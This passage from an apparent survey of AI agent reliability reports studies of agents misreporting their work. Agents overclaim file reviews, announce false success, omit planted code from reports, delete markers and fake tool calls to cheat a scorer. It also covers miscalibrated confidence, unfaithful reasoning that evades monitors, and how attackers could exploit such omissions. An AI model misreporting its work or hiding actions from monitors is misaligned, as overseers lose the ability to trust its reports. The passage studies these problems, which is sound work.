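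GPT-6 Astra was the only model that never ran the planted code. In all six trials, it started Python from outside the folder. It voiced no concern about the file, so an observer who judged safety by stated caution would not have identified it as the safest model in the experiment.

Most final reports left the problem out. The code ran in 62 trials, and agents voiced some awareness of the risk in 46 of them, but only 13 reports mentioned it. In at least 33 trials, an agent noted something while working and omitted it from the report. The agent identified the shadowing in 28 trials, but in others counted as awareness it may only have remarked that the file wrote something extra when loaded. An agent that saw no danger in this might not have thought it worth reporting.

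Three of the 13 reports that mentioned the problem said the code had not run. It had run twice in one of those trials, six times in another and 19 times in the third, which used GLM-5.3. These may have been honest mistakes, since a library can load the file without the agent requesting it by name, but they still misinform the person reading the report.

Inspecting the folder afterwards could also have given the wrong answer. The agent deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwrote it in four others. GPT-5.6 Luna did both, deleting the marker in one trial and replacing it with a summary of its work in another. The agents may have been tidying up, but a person who looked for the marker would have concluded that the planted code never ran. In one trial the code did not run, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been, so a person could have concluded that the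 code had run.

Yang and colleagues could tell these cases apart because a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every time a file appeared, changed, moved or disappeared. They matched these events with the times of the agent's commands, and counted the code as having run only when both records agreed. If the agent deleted the marker, the file history still showed when the marker had first appeared. The history also included later writes, so the researchers could count repeated runs.

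Each model had only six trials, without network access, and some may have recognised that they were in a test, so the rates could be quite different in everyday work. Monitoring was also easier than it would be in a real attack, because the researchers knew which file to watch. An administrator looking through thousands of ordinary changes would first have to work out which one mattered. If the planted code had read a password and sent it away without changing any file, the history would not have shown it. Detecting that would require a record of network traffic like the one Lan and colleagues used.

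## Final reports that differ from what the agent did

In the module-shadowing experiment, most final reports did not mention the planted code. Reports can be just as unreliable when nobody has planted anything. Suppose a user asks an agent to review 100 files and run the project's tests, and the agent opens only 60 of the files. It may claim that it read all 100, or list its findings without mentioning the other 40, leading the user to assume a full review. It may also start the tests and report that they passed without checking the results.

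An *overclaim* is a statement in a final report that the agent did something when the trace shows it did not. Unlike an ordinary factual error, such as a wrong date, an overclaim can be detected without outside knowledge, by comparing the report with the trace. The quality of the work doesn't matter, so an agent that reads 60 files and says it read 100 has overclaimed even if it found every bug.

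An overclaim doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive. The trace can show that the model had the correct information when it wrote the report, but not why it wrote something else. Some researchers call such reports deceptive anyway, meaning only that they make a task look more successful than the trace shows it was.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five tests to measure this. In each test, an agent is given between 100 and 519 files to review and must write a one-page brief. Three of the tests involve code: auditing a billing service's security, reviewing the configuration of a company's servers, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two involve documents: vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software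 team's next few weeks from its backlog.

The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents, and the prompt asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. They tested eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line agents and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each proprietary model's context could hold all the files in any one task. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs in total.

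The researchers counted a file as opened if a tool result gave the agent or a subagent at least one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is generous, since in 17.8% of the runs counted as opening every file, the agent received less than half of the lines.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the agents' claims. It received the final message, the brief and a list of the files the agent had and had not opened. It counted an incomplete review as an overclaim if the agent explicitly claimed to have read files in full, had left at least one of them unopened, and gave no qualification that excused the gap. It counted the review as an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, and as an omission if the agent neither disclosed it nor made an explicit false claim.

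Agents opened every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs (32.1%). In the other 774, they overclaimed in 409 reports, failed to mention the unopened files in 213 and admitted leaving files unopened in 152. The overclaims and omissions add up to 622 misleading reports, or 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The rate among the 988 runs whose reports admitted no gap may be more useful to a user. In 63% of those runs, the agent had left files unopened.

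| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Omitted the gap | Overclaimed | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
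| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |

In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 code files and told the user it had read every one, "not a sample".

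A report could leave out important information even if every statement in it was true. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file does not show its contents to the model. Other reports were honest about such gaps. In one run, Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and described the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its account.

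The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each task, so they could check whether agents that left files unread missed more of them. Agents that opened every file missed 342 of 1,055 defects (32.4%, counting each defect once per run). Agents that overclaimed missed 720 of 1,237 (58.2%), about 1.8 times the rate. Those that omitted the gap missed 273 of 650 (42.0%). The agents that admitted the gap did worst, missing 367 of 478 (76.8%), but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

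The claim itself doesn't cause agents to miss defects. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not.

An agent can open a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model one of the defective proofs by itself, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly, approved the proof, and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. The trace would accurately show that the agent had opened the file. A trace can therefore disprove a claim to have read something more easily than a claim to have understood it.

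In a separate experiment, the researchers ran six models 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. But admissions that a review was incomplete fell from 66 to 12, so the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty, which is fair for the reviews that remained incomplete. A user would still have received fewer misleading reports overall, 183 instead of 276.

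The five tasks don't represent all agent work. The researchers made the collections of files large and tangled, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Agents may behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. When the judge assessed each incomplete review eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

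### Results the agent never saw

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea found an agent that reported a payment it had no evidence of making. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the agent had to book flights on a website and add them to a calendar. The agent clicked "Pay". The browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed, but the agent only waited, and then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form.

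The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two calendar events with flight numbers, times, a reservation number and the word "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete. A user who doubted that message might well have checked the calendar and found two entries that seemed to support it.

In another of the institutes' tests, an agent had to email a new employee and attach the company handbook. It noted while working that it could not attach the file, then sent an email saying the handbook was attached. A customer-service agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on their account, then recorded that it had not revealed them. In both cases, the correct information was in the agent's context.

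Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents announce success after failing. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those they told the customer that they had done the job. That is 36% of the failures but only 6% of all conversations, far below the rate of misleading reports in OverclaimBench, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the type of task.

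Whether someone else can check the result also seems to matter. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the outcome. Advani cautions that one such setting isn't enough to show that the checking caused the difference.

In an earlier set of experiments, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete because tools were broken, documents were missing or files didn't contain the answer. The title compares the agents to employees who hide bad news from their managers. When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents answered without reporting the failure an average of 62.5% of the time, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When a user asked for a document that did not exist online,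 the agents invented one and presented it as real 45% of the time, and in some of these cases they went on to analyse it.

The researchers changed the instructions for three of the worst models. Telling them not to guess and to report problems promptly cut the misreporting rate from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping the demand for a fixed answer format lowered the rate from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Some of the original misreporting may therefore have come from the user's instructions, since an agent that may only reply with one of four options cannot report that the file would not open. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

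### Progress reports and replies that people can't use

Some agent software relies on the model to announce when a task is finished, so a wrong announcement can stop the work early as well as mislead the user. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix a customer's slow internet connection. The task required a speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent had measured 27.5 but declared the task done, and the software stopped.

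The researchers asked agents to end each message to a customer with a label for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or complete. They compared each label with the actual state of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the correct label at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but no more than 12% of the time in between. Four of the 11 models that attempted the full set of telecom tasks usually left the label out.

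Most of the wrong labels understated the agent's progress. Among the five models that were least accurate in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were much more accurate mid-task but labelled finished tasks correctly only 48% to 64% of the time. All of their wrong labels for finished tasks understated their progress.

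A change in circumstances could reverse this caution. In a second set of tests on nine models, the researchers removed a tool the agent still needed and told it that another system would handle the remaining step. The share of reports that called the task complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, even though the task was no closer to completion. An agent might have meant only that its own part was finished. Wang and colleagues made both changes at once, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

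A reader can also learn very little from an accurate report. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the person who requested the work could understand the agent's reply from what they had already seen. Eight models worked on research and business projects for a scripted user, and 258 of their 480 replies (54%) failed the test.

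The most common fault was referring to something only the agent had seen, such as calling a paper "R07" after its number in a search tool. Many replies used names the agent had invented for its own files and experiments, and 73 did not answer the request. Replies that followed three or more rounds of tool calls failed 70% of the time, so the agents were hardest to understand when they had the most to report. Another language model scored the replies, and it agreed with the majority of five people on 82% of the 300 replies they also assessed.

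Telling the agent that the user had not seen its work made no significant difference. Listing what the reply had to contain, including an answer to the latest question and a definition of every unfamiliar name, reduced failures from 52% to 43% on a subset of the replies. It also reduced factual errors and omissions from 1.41 per reply to 1.07. Having a second model rewrite the reply reduced failures to 36%.

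Clear writing and accurate reporting seem to be separate skills. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of unusable replies in this study, at 30%, but misled the user in 94.9% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of unusable replies, at 82%, but the lowest rate of misleading reviews. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but a user who trusts the agent that writes most clearly could easily choose one that misreports its work.

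### How often it happens in real use

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real work, covers 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents. It identifies 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In about 3,640 of them (22.58%), the agent had misreported its own work. Typically, it said that a feature worked or a test had passed, and the developer contradicted it in the next message.

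That percentage is a share of the complaints, not of the sessions. The total comes to about 18 episodes per 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. More importantly, the method can only find false reports that a developer noticed and mentioned. It misses those that a developer believed, and those where the developer fixed the problem without comment. The true number is probably higher, and the missing cases include the ones that matter most for security.

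Tang and colleagues found that complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reports. This growth was not statistically significant when they analyzed agents in code editors and agents in terminals separately, so it may partly reflect a shift from one to the other. In about 90% of all the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust.

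Figures for other categories are very different. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies only 1.9% of 6,623 user-reported failures as "deceptive optimization", where an agent appears to succeed without achieving what the user wanted. One user described an agent that marked support tickets as resolved before the customers had confirmed a fix. This category is narrower in one respect, because it covers gaming a task or a measure of success rather than every inaccurate statement about the work.

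Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how many of an agent's actions its final report mentions. In 5,851 real sessions, most of which probably also appear in Tang's data, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The method somewhat exaggerates the omissions because it matches each statement to at most one action. If an agent ran tests ten times and reported "I ran the tests", only one run would count as mentioned. A good summary also leaves most things out. But reports were no less detailed in sessions that later needed a person's correction, so users couldn't identify those sessions by the level of detail.

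When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to be closer to the plan than to what the agent had done. A false report can easily arise this way, because the plan is still in the model's context and describes what the user expects to hear.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false statements by having a language model compare each statement with the log, but they had to abandon the attempt. In a sample they checked by hand, the model accepted 37 of the 63 statements that the log did not support.

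### Whether training rewards the appearance of success

A popular explanation for false reports is that reinforcement learning can reward them. In this training method, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the final report but doesn't check the trace, an agent that reads 60 of 100 files and claims to have read them all gets the same score as one that really did, for less work. It also gets a higher score than an agent that reads 60 and says so. Over many rounds, the model learns to claim that it has finished even when it hasn't.

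Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of their results, along with another that doesn't require a grader that can be fooled. If the training tasks are so easy that the agent always finishes them, then finishing the work and saying that it is finished are always rewarded together, and the model may learn to pursue either one. Nobody could tell which it had learned until it met a task so long or tedious that it might say it had finished when it hadn't.

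According to Smyth and colleagues, the research organisation Transluce reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to take actions it never took. OpenAI later blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

That training may have helped with the kind of task it covered. In Guo's tests, GPT-5 never concealed that a requested document did not exist, while the other models concealed this at least 42% of the time. But any improvement did not extend to every task. GPT-5 concealed the lack of a download tool in 72.5% of cases, and the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

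Advani tested five language models as monitors that judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The models were much more likely to judge a task complete when the agent used confident wording such as "successfully", whatever the actual outcome. Instructing them to work through a checklist did not solve the problem. Advani did not test the models as graders in training, but a grader with the same weakness would reward confident reports of failed work.

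Models also respond to incentives stated in a prompt. *DecepEval* (2026) describes a coding agent whose instructions said that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. The agent recognized that the defect remained but overstated how much it had completed. In all three types of task, misleading reports were more common under such pressure than with neutral instructions.

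Other findings fit this explanation less well. In the progress-report study, newer models often failed to notice that they had finished, which we wouldn't expect if training simply rewarded claims of completion. Guo and colleagues also point to a more mundane cause. A tool failure often reaches the model as a short line of text with no instruction on how to respond, so the model may treat it as a minor problem and carry on.

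To test the grading explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, with one grader that sees only the first copy's final reports and another that also checks the second copy's traces. If the first copy overclaimed more often, the grader would be the likely cause. None of these studies ran this test. Tang and colleagues offer the explanation only as one possibility, and Smyth and colleagues say testing it was beyond the scope of their work.

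Checking the trace might also give agents a reason to tamper with it, so a grader needs a trace that the agent cannot alter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues report that the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and experimented with tampering. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

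AI companies have started to check their own models for this problem. Anthropic now scores its Claude 5 models for "false completion claims" in their system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks. It also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI, in its system card for GPT-5.6, lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour it saw in coding work.

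### What an attacker gains

OverclaimBench and the studies of real sessions did not involve attackers, but their results suggest several ways an attacker could benefit from reports people already accept.

The simplest way for an attacker to keep an action out of the final report is to rely on what agents normally omit. In the eBay experiment, the agent's replies rarely mentioned the data it had sent out. Reports from real coding sessions also leave out most actions, so an attacker may not need to add an instruction to hide anything.

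An attacker could also contribute a harmful change to a project whose maintainers use an agent to review code. If the agent skips the file but writes that it read everything, the maintainers will wrongly believe that the change passed review. A similar failure happened by accident in OverclaimBench, where Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read a company's full server configuration but had left 22 of 100 files unopened. These included the only file with a planted defect, a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. Agents read the smallest share of the text in the two largest collections, so an attacker might make the agent more likely to miss the harmful change by adding a lot of harmless material.

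An attacker could also make a safety check fail without touching the agent. If a security scanner stops working or a website doesn't supply a document, the agent may guess the result and present it as real, as the models in Guo's experiments often did. A planted statement that another system will perform the check could encourage this. A similar statement was part of the change that raised false reports of completion to 64.4%, although those agents had also lost a tool they needed.

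False reports are common enough to help an attacker avoid detection. If a company discovers that an agent wrongly claimed to have finished a security review, the most likely explanation is that the agent overstated its work without any attack. Staff may correct the work without looking for planted instructions, especially if they have seen the same mistake several times that month.

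## Confidence and reasoning that do not reflect the model's internal state

A user can compare a final report with the trace, but the trace doesn't record how sure the model was or what led it to an answer. People have to judge both from what the model writes, such as a stated percentage, a firm or hesitant tone, or reasoning given beside the answer. Like a final report, these signs of confidence and reasoning can be inaccurate.

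### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks an assistant when a company opened its first factory, and it replies "1987". The model has an *internal probability* for this answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

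$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the answer in order. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens already written.

The model's *verbalized confidence* is the certainty it expresses in words or as a percentage, such as "I'm 95% sure". The *reader's confidence* is how likely the reader thinks it is that the answer is right. Most replies don't include a percentage, so the reader often has to judge by tone alone.

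The model divides its probability among different wordings of the same fact, so the internal probability is not quite the chance that the answer is correct. Researchers therefore also use other internal signals, such as the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating a model's internal probabilities and its verbalized confidence as interchangeable. Either can be accurate when the other is not. Users and most programs that act on a model's output receive only the text.

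### A reader who is too sure

Confidence is *calibrated* when it agrees with how often the answers are right. Of all the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level. The usual measure of how far confidence departs from this is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence. For each bin, they find the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

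$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the total number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in that bin, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in it.

Suppose a reader receives 100 answers and feels 90% sure of each one, but only 60 are right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the calculation is short:

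$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{100}{100} \times |0.60 - 0.90| = 0.30$$

The reader expects 10 mistakes and gets 40. If they check only the answers they feel less than 80% sure about, they check none. The model's internal signals might have given each answer a 60% chance of being correct. In that case, the model's own calibration error would be zero, and the whole gap would be between the model's confidence and the reader's.

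A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every one of those answers is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help the reader find the 40 wrong ones. That requires higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called *discrimination*. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect discrimination scores 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness scores 0.5.

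*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence signal is well calibrated but poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of the correct ones, so a developer may prefer to leave the errors in.

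Few developers publish figures that would let a user judge any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, although all reported results on dozens of other tests. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration.

### Stated confidence near its maximum

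A small model can state near-maximum confidence in almost every answer even when its internal activity separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 1,000 trivia questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. The model reported near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, but only 57.2% were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, little better than chance. Probes of its internal activity scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on where Cacioli placed them.

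Cacioli then tried to train the model to state its confidence more accurately. The first attempt, which was preregistered, made its stated confidence slightly less accurate. Cacioli had trained the model only on questions it usually answered correctly, so nearly every training example had high confidence. When Cacioli added questions the model usually got wrong, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.774. The retrained model gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. Answers given 5% were correct 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were correct 77.1% of the time. The model's accuracy on trivia questions also fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli describes this second result as exploratory, but it suggests that training can bring out information the model wasn't expressing.

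Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two small models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They then replaced confidently wrong answers with the correct ones and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases, the model gave the correct answer a much lower confidence rating than it had given its own wrong answer.

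The researchers used those cases to trace the inflated confidence to a *circuit*, a set of connected components inside the model. The circuit contained less than 0.6% of the model's connections, but removing it eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high figures over low ones.

On a set of questions about less well-known facts, adjusting ten components of the circuit reduced the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in one model and from 0.570 to 0.018 in the other. However, a model that stated the same suitably low confidence for every answer would also have a low ECE, so these results alone don't show that the adjusted models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Making such an adjustment also requires access to a model's internals, which most users of commercial products don't have.

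Some of the overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a possible answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. On average, the models were more confident when the same answer appeared as their own, by about 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from phrases such as "very high". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

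The same study found that most of the problem begins in the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training raised the models' accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised the ECE of their internal probabilities by 0.131. One likely reason is that most tests give zero to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. False reports of completed work have a similar explanation, in which a grader rewards an agent for appearing to succeed.

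Newer and larger models may do much better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and kept 99 after checking the answer key. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, with an ECE below 0.05 for both. However, DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Claude eight, so these figures are imprecise.

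The confidence figure also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they reworded the request but left the answer unchanged, the figure crossed 80% for between 4% and 9% of answers. In a further test, DeepSeek wrote short biographies and attached a confidence figure to each claim. The figures averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for claims that it contradicted, though there were only five of the latter. A reader would probably have accepted a claim marked 83%.

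### How often models guess

Current models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, measures this with a "hallucination rate". The rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or refused to answer. A model that guessed wrongly whenever it lacked the answer would score 100%, and one that refused each time would score 0%.

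Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) covered Google's and Anthropic's leading models, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) added two OpenAI models.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
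| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |

The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the top line is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. These two shares can differ widely, as they do for Claude Fable 5.2. At maximum effort, it has the best accuracy on the test, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals, so the two results imply that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it failed, but about 87% of the answers it gave were right.

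A low rate isn't proof of a good model either, since the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on its medium setting and at a higher rate on its high setting.

OpenAI's models have improved. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so comparing these rates with the November figures would be unreliable.

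The test records whether a model answered but not how sure it sounded. It therefore doesn't distinguish "possibly 1987" from "1987", though only the first gives the reader some warning that the answer may be wrong.

### How people read confidence

People who can't check an answer have to judge it partly by its tone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research showing that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

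In an early study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared the internal confidence of three language models with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The readers were less well calibrated than the models and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, so that doubtful answers sounded doubtful. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that better wording can narrow the gaps without a better model. The model already had some of the information readers lacked, and readers used it when the wording conveyed it.

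Showing people more about a model's uncertainty does not always help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult medical questions using prepared AI answers, four right and four wrong. They divided them into four equal groups. The first saw only the answers. The second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web.

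| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted the AI's answer | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, the opposite of what a warning should do. Scores for the whole answer or for each argument made people less confident in their own final answers but no less likely to accept the AI's. In every group, people accepted wrong answers about half the time or slightly more.

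The diagram of arguments also reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and they searched the web less often. One participant explained that the AI tool seemed to have summarized all the key information. The researchers suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But their judgments were no more accurate, so for judging answers, the diagram replaced a useful check with a less useful one.

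The quality of the scores probably limited what any display could achieve. The researchers took two of the three kinds from the model's own statements about its confidence and the third, the scores for words, from token probabilities. They deliberately kept misleading scores to reflect current practice. Because the displays differed in their graphics and the source of their scores, the experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused the differences in results. It does show that people may check less when a display looks thorough, even if its figures are poor.

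### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning can be very informative. In Wiz's GhostApproval tests, it sometimes identified a dangerous target that the approval prompt did not show. But the reasoning is also text the model generates, and it can omit whatever determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

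Researchers call a model's reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. In the standard test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option, which may be wrong. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

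Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in 2025. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models tested in the Anthropic study, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a way to understand these omissions. Information from the prompt can reach the answer through the reasoning or directly, because the model can still access the prompt when it writes the answer. If a hint reaches the answer directly, it can change the answer while leaving the reasoning almost the same.

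The researchers measure this by blocking parts of the text from the model's view as it answers. They compare its answers when everything is visible, only the reasoning is visible, and only the prompt is visible. If the reasoning alone leads to the right answer but so does the prompt alone, the reasoning is sufficient but not necessary, and the model may have written it to justify an answer it would have given anyway.

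*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that a model can keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. A person watching the text appear would think the model was still deciding.

Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't do the task without it, according to other work that the same study cites. This is encouraging for oversight of complicated actions, since a model that has to plan a long series of steps will probably have to write some of them down. It is less helpful for simple decisions, such as which supplier to choose or whether to believe a sentence on a web page, because a model may not need any written reasoning to make them.

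Reasoning can omit a cause without looking incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that other researchers now distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, whether an observer can use the reasoning to detect what matters. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor. Training against a monitor that reads the reasoning is also risky. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained this way could write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something harmful.

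### Shortened reasoning

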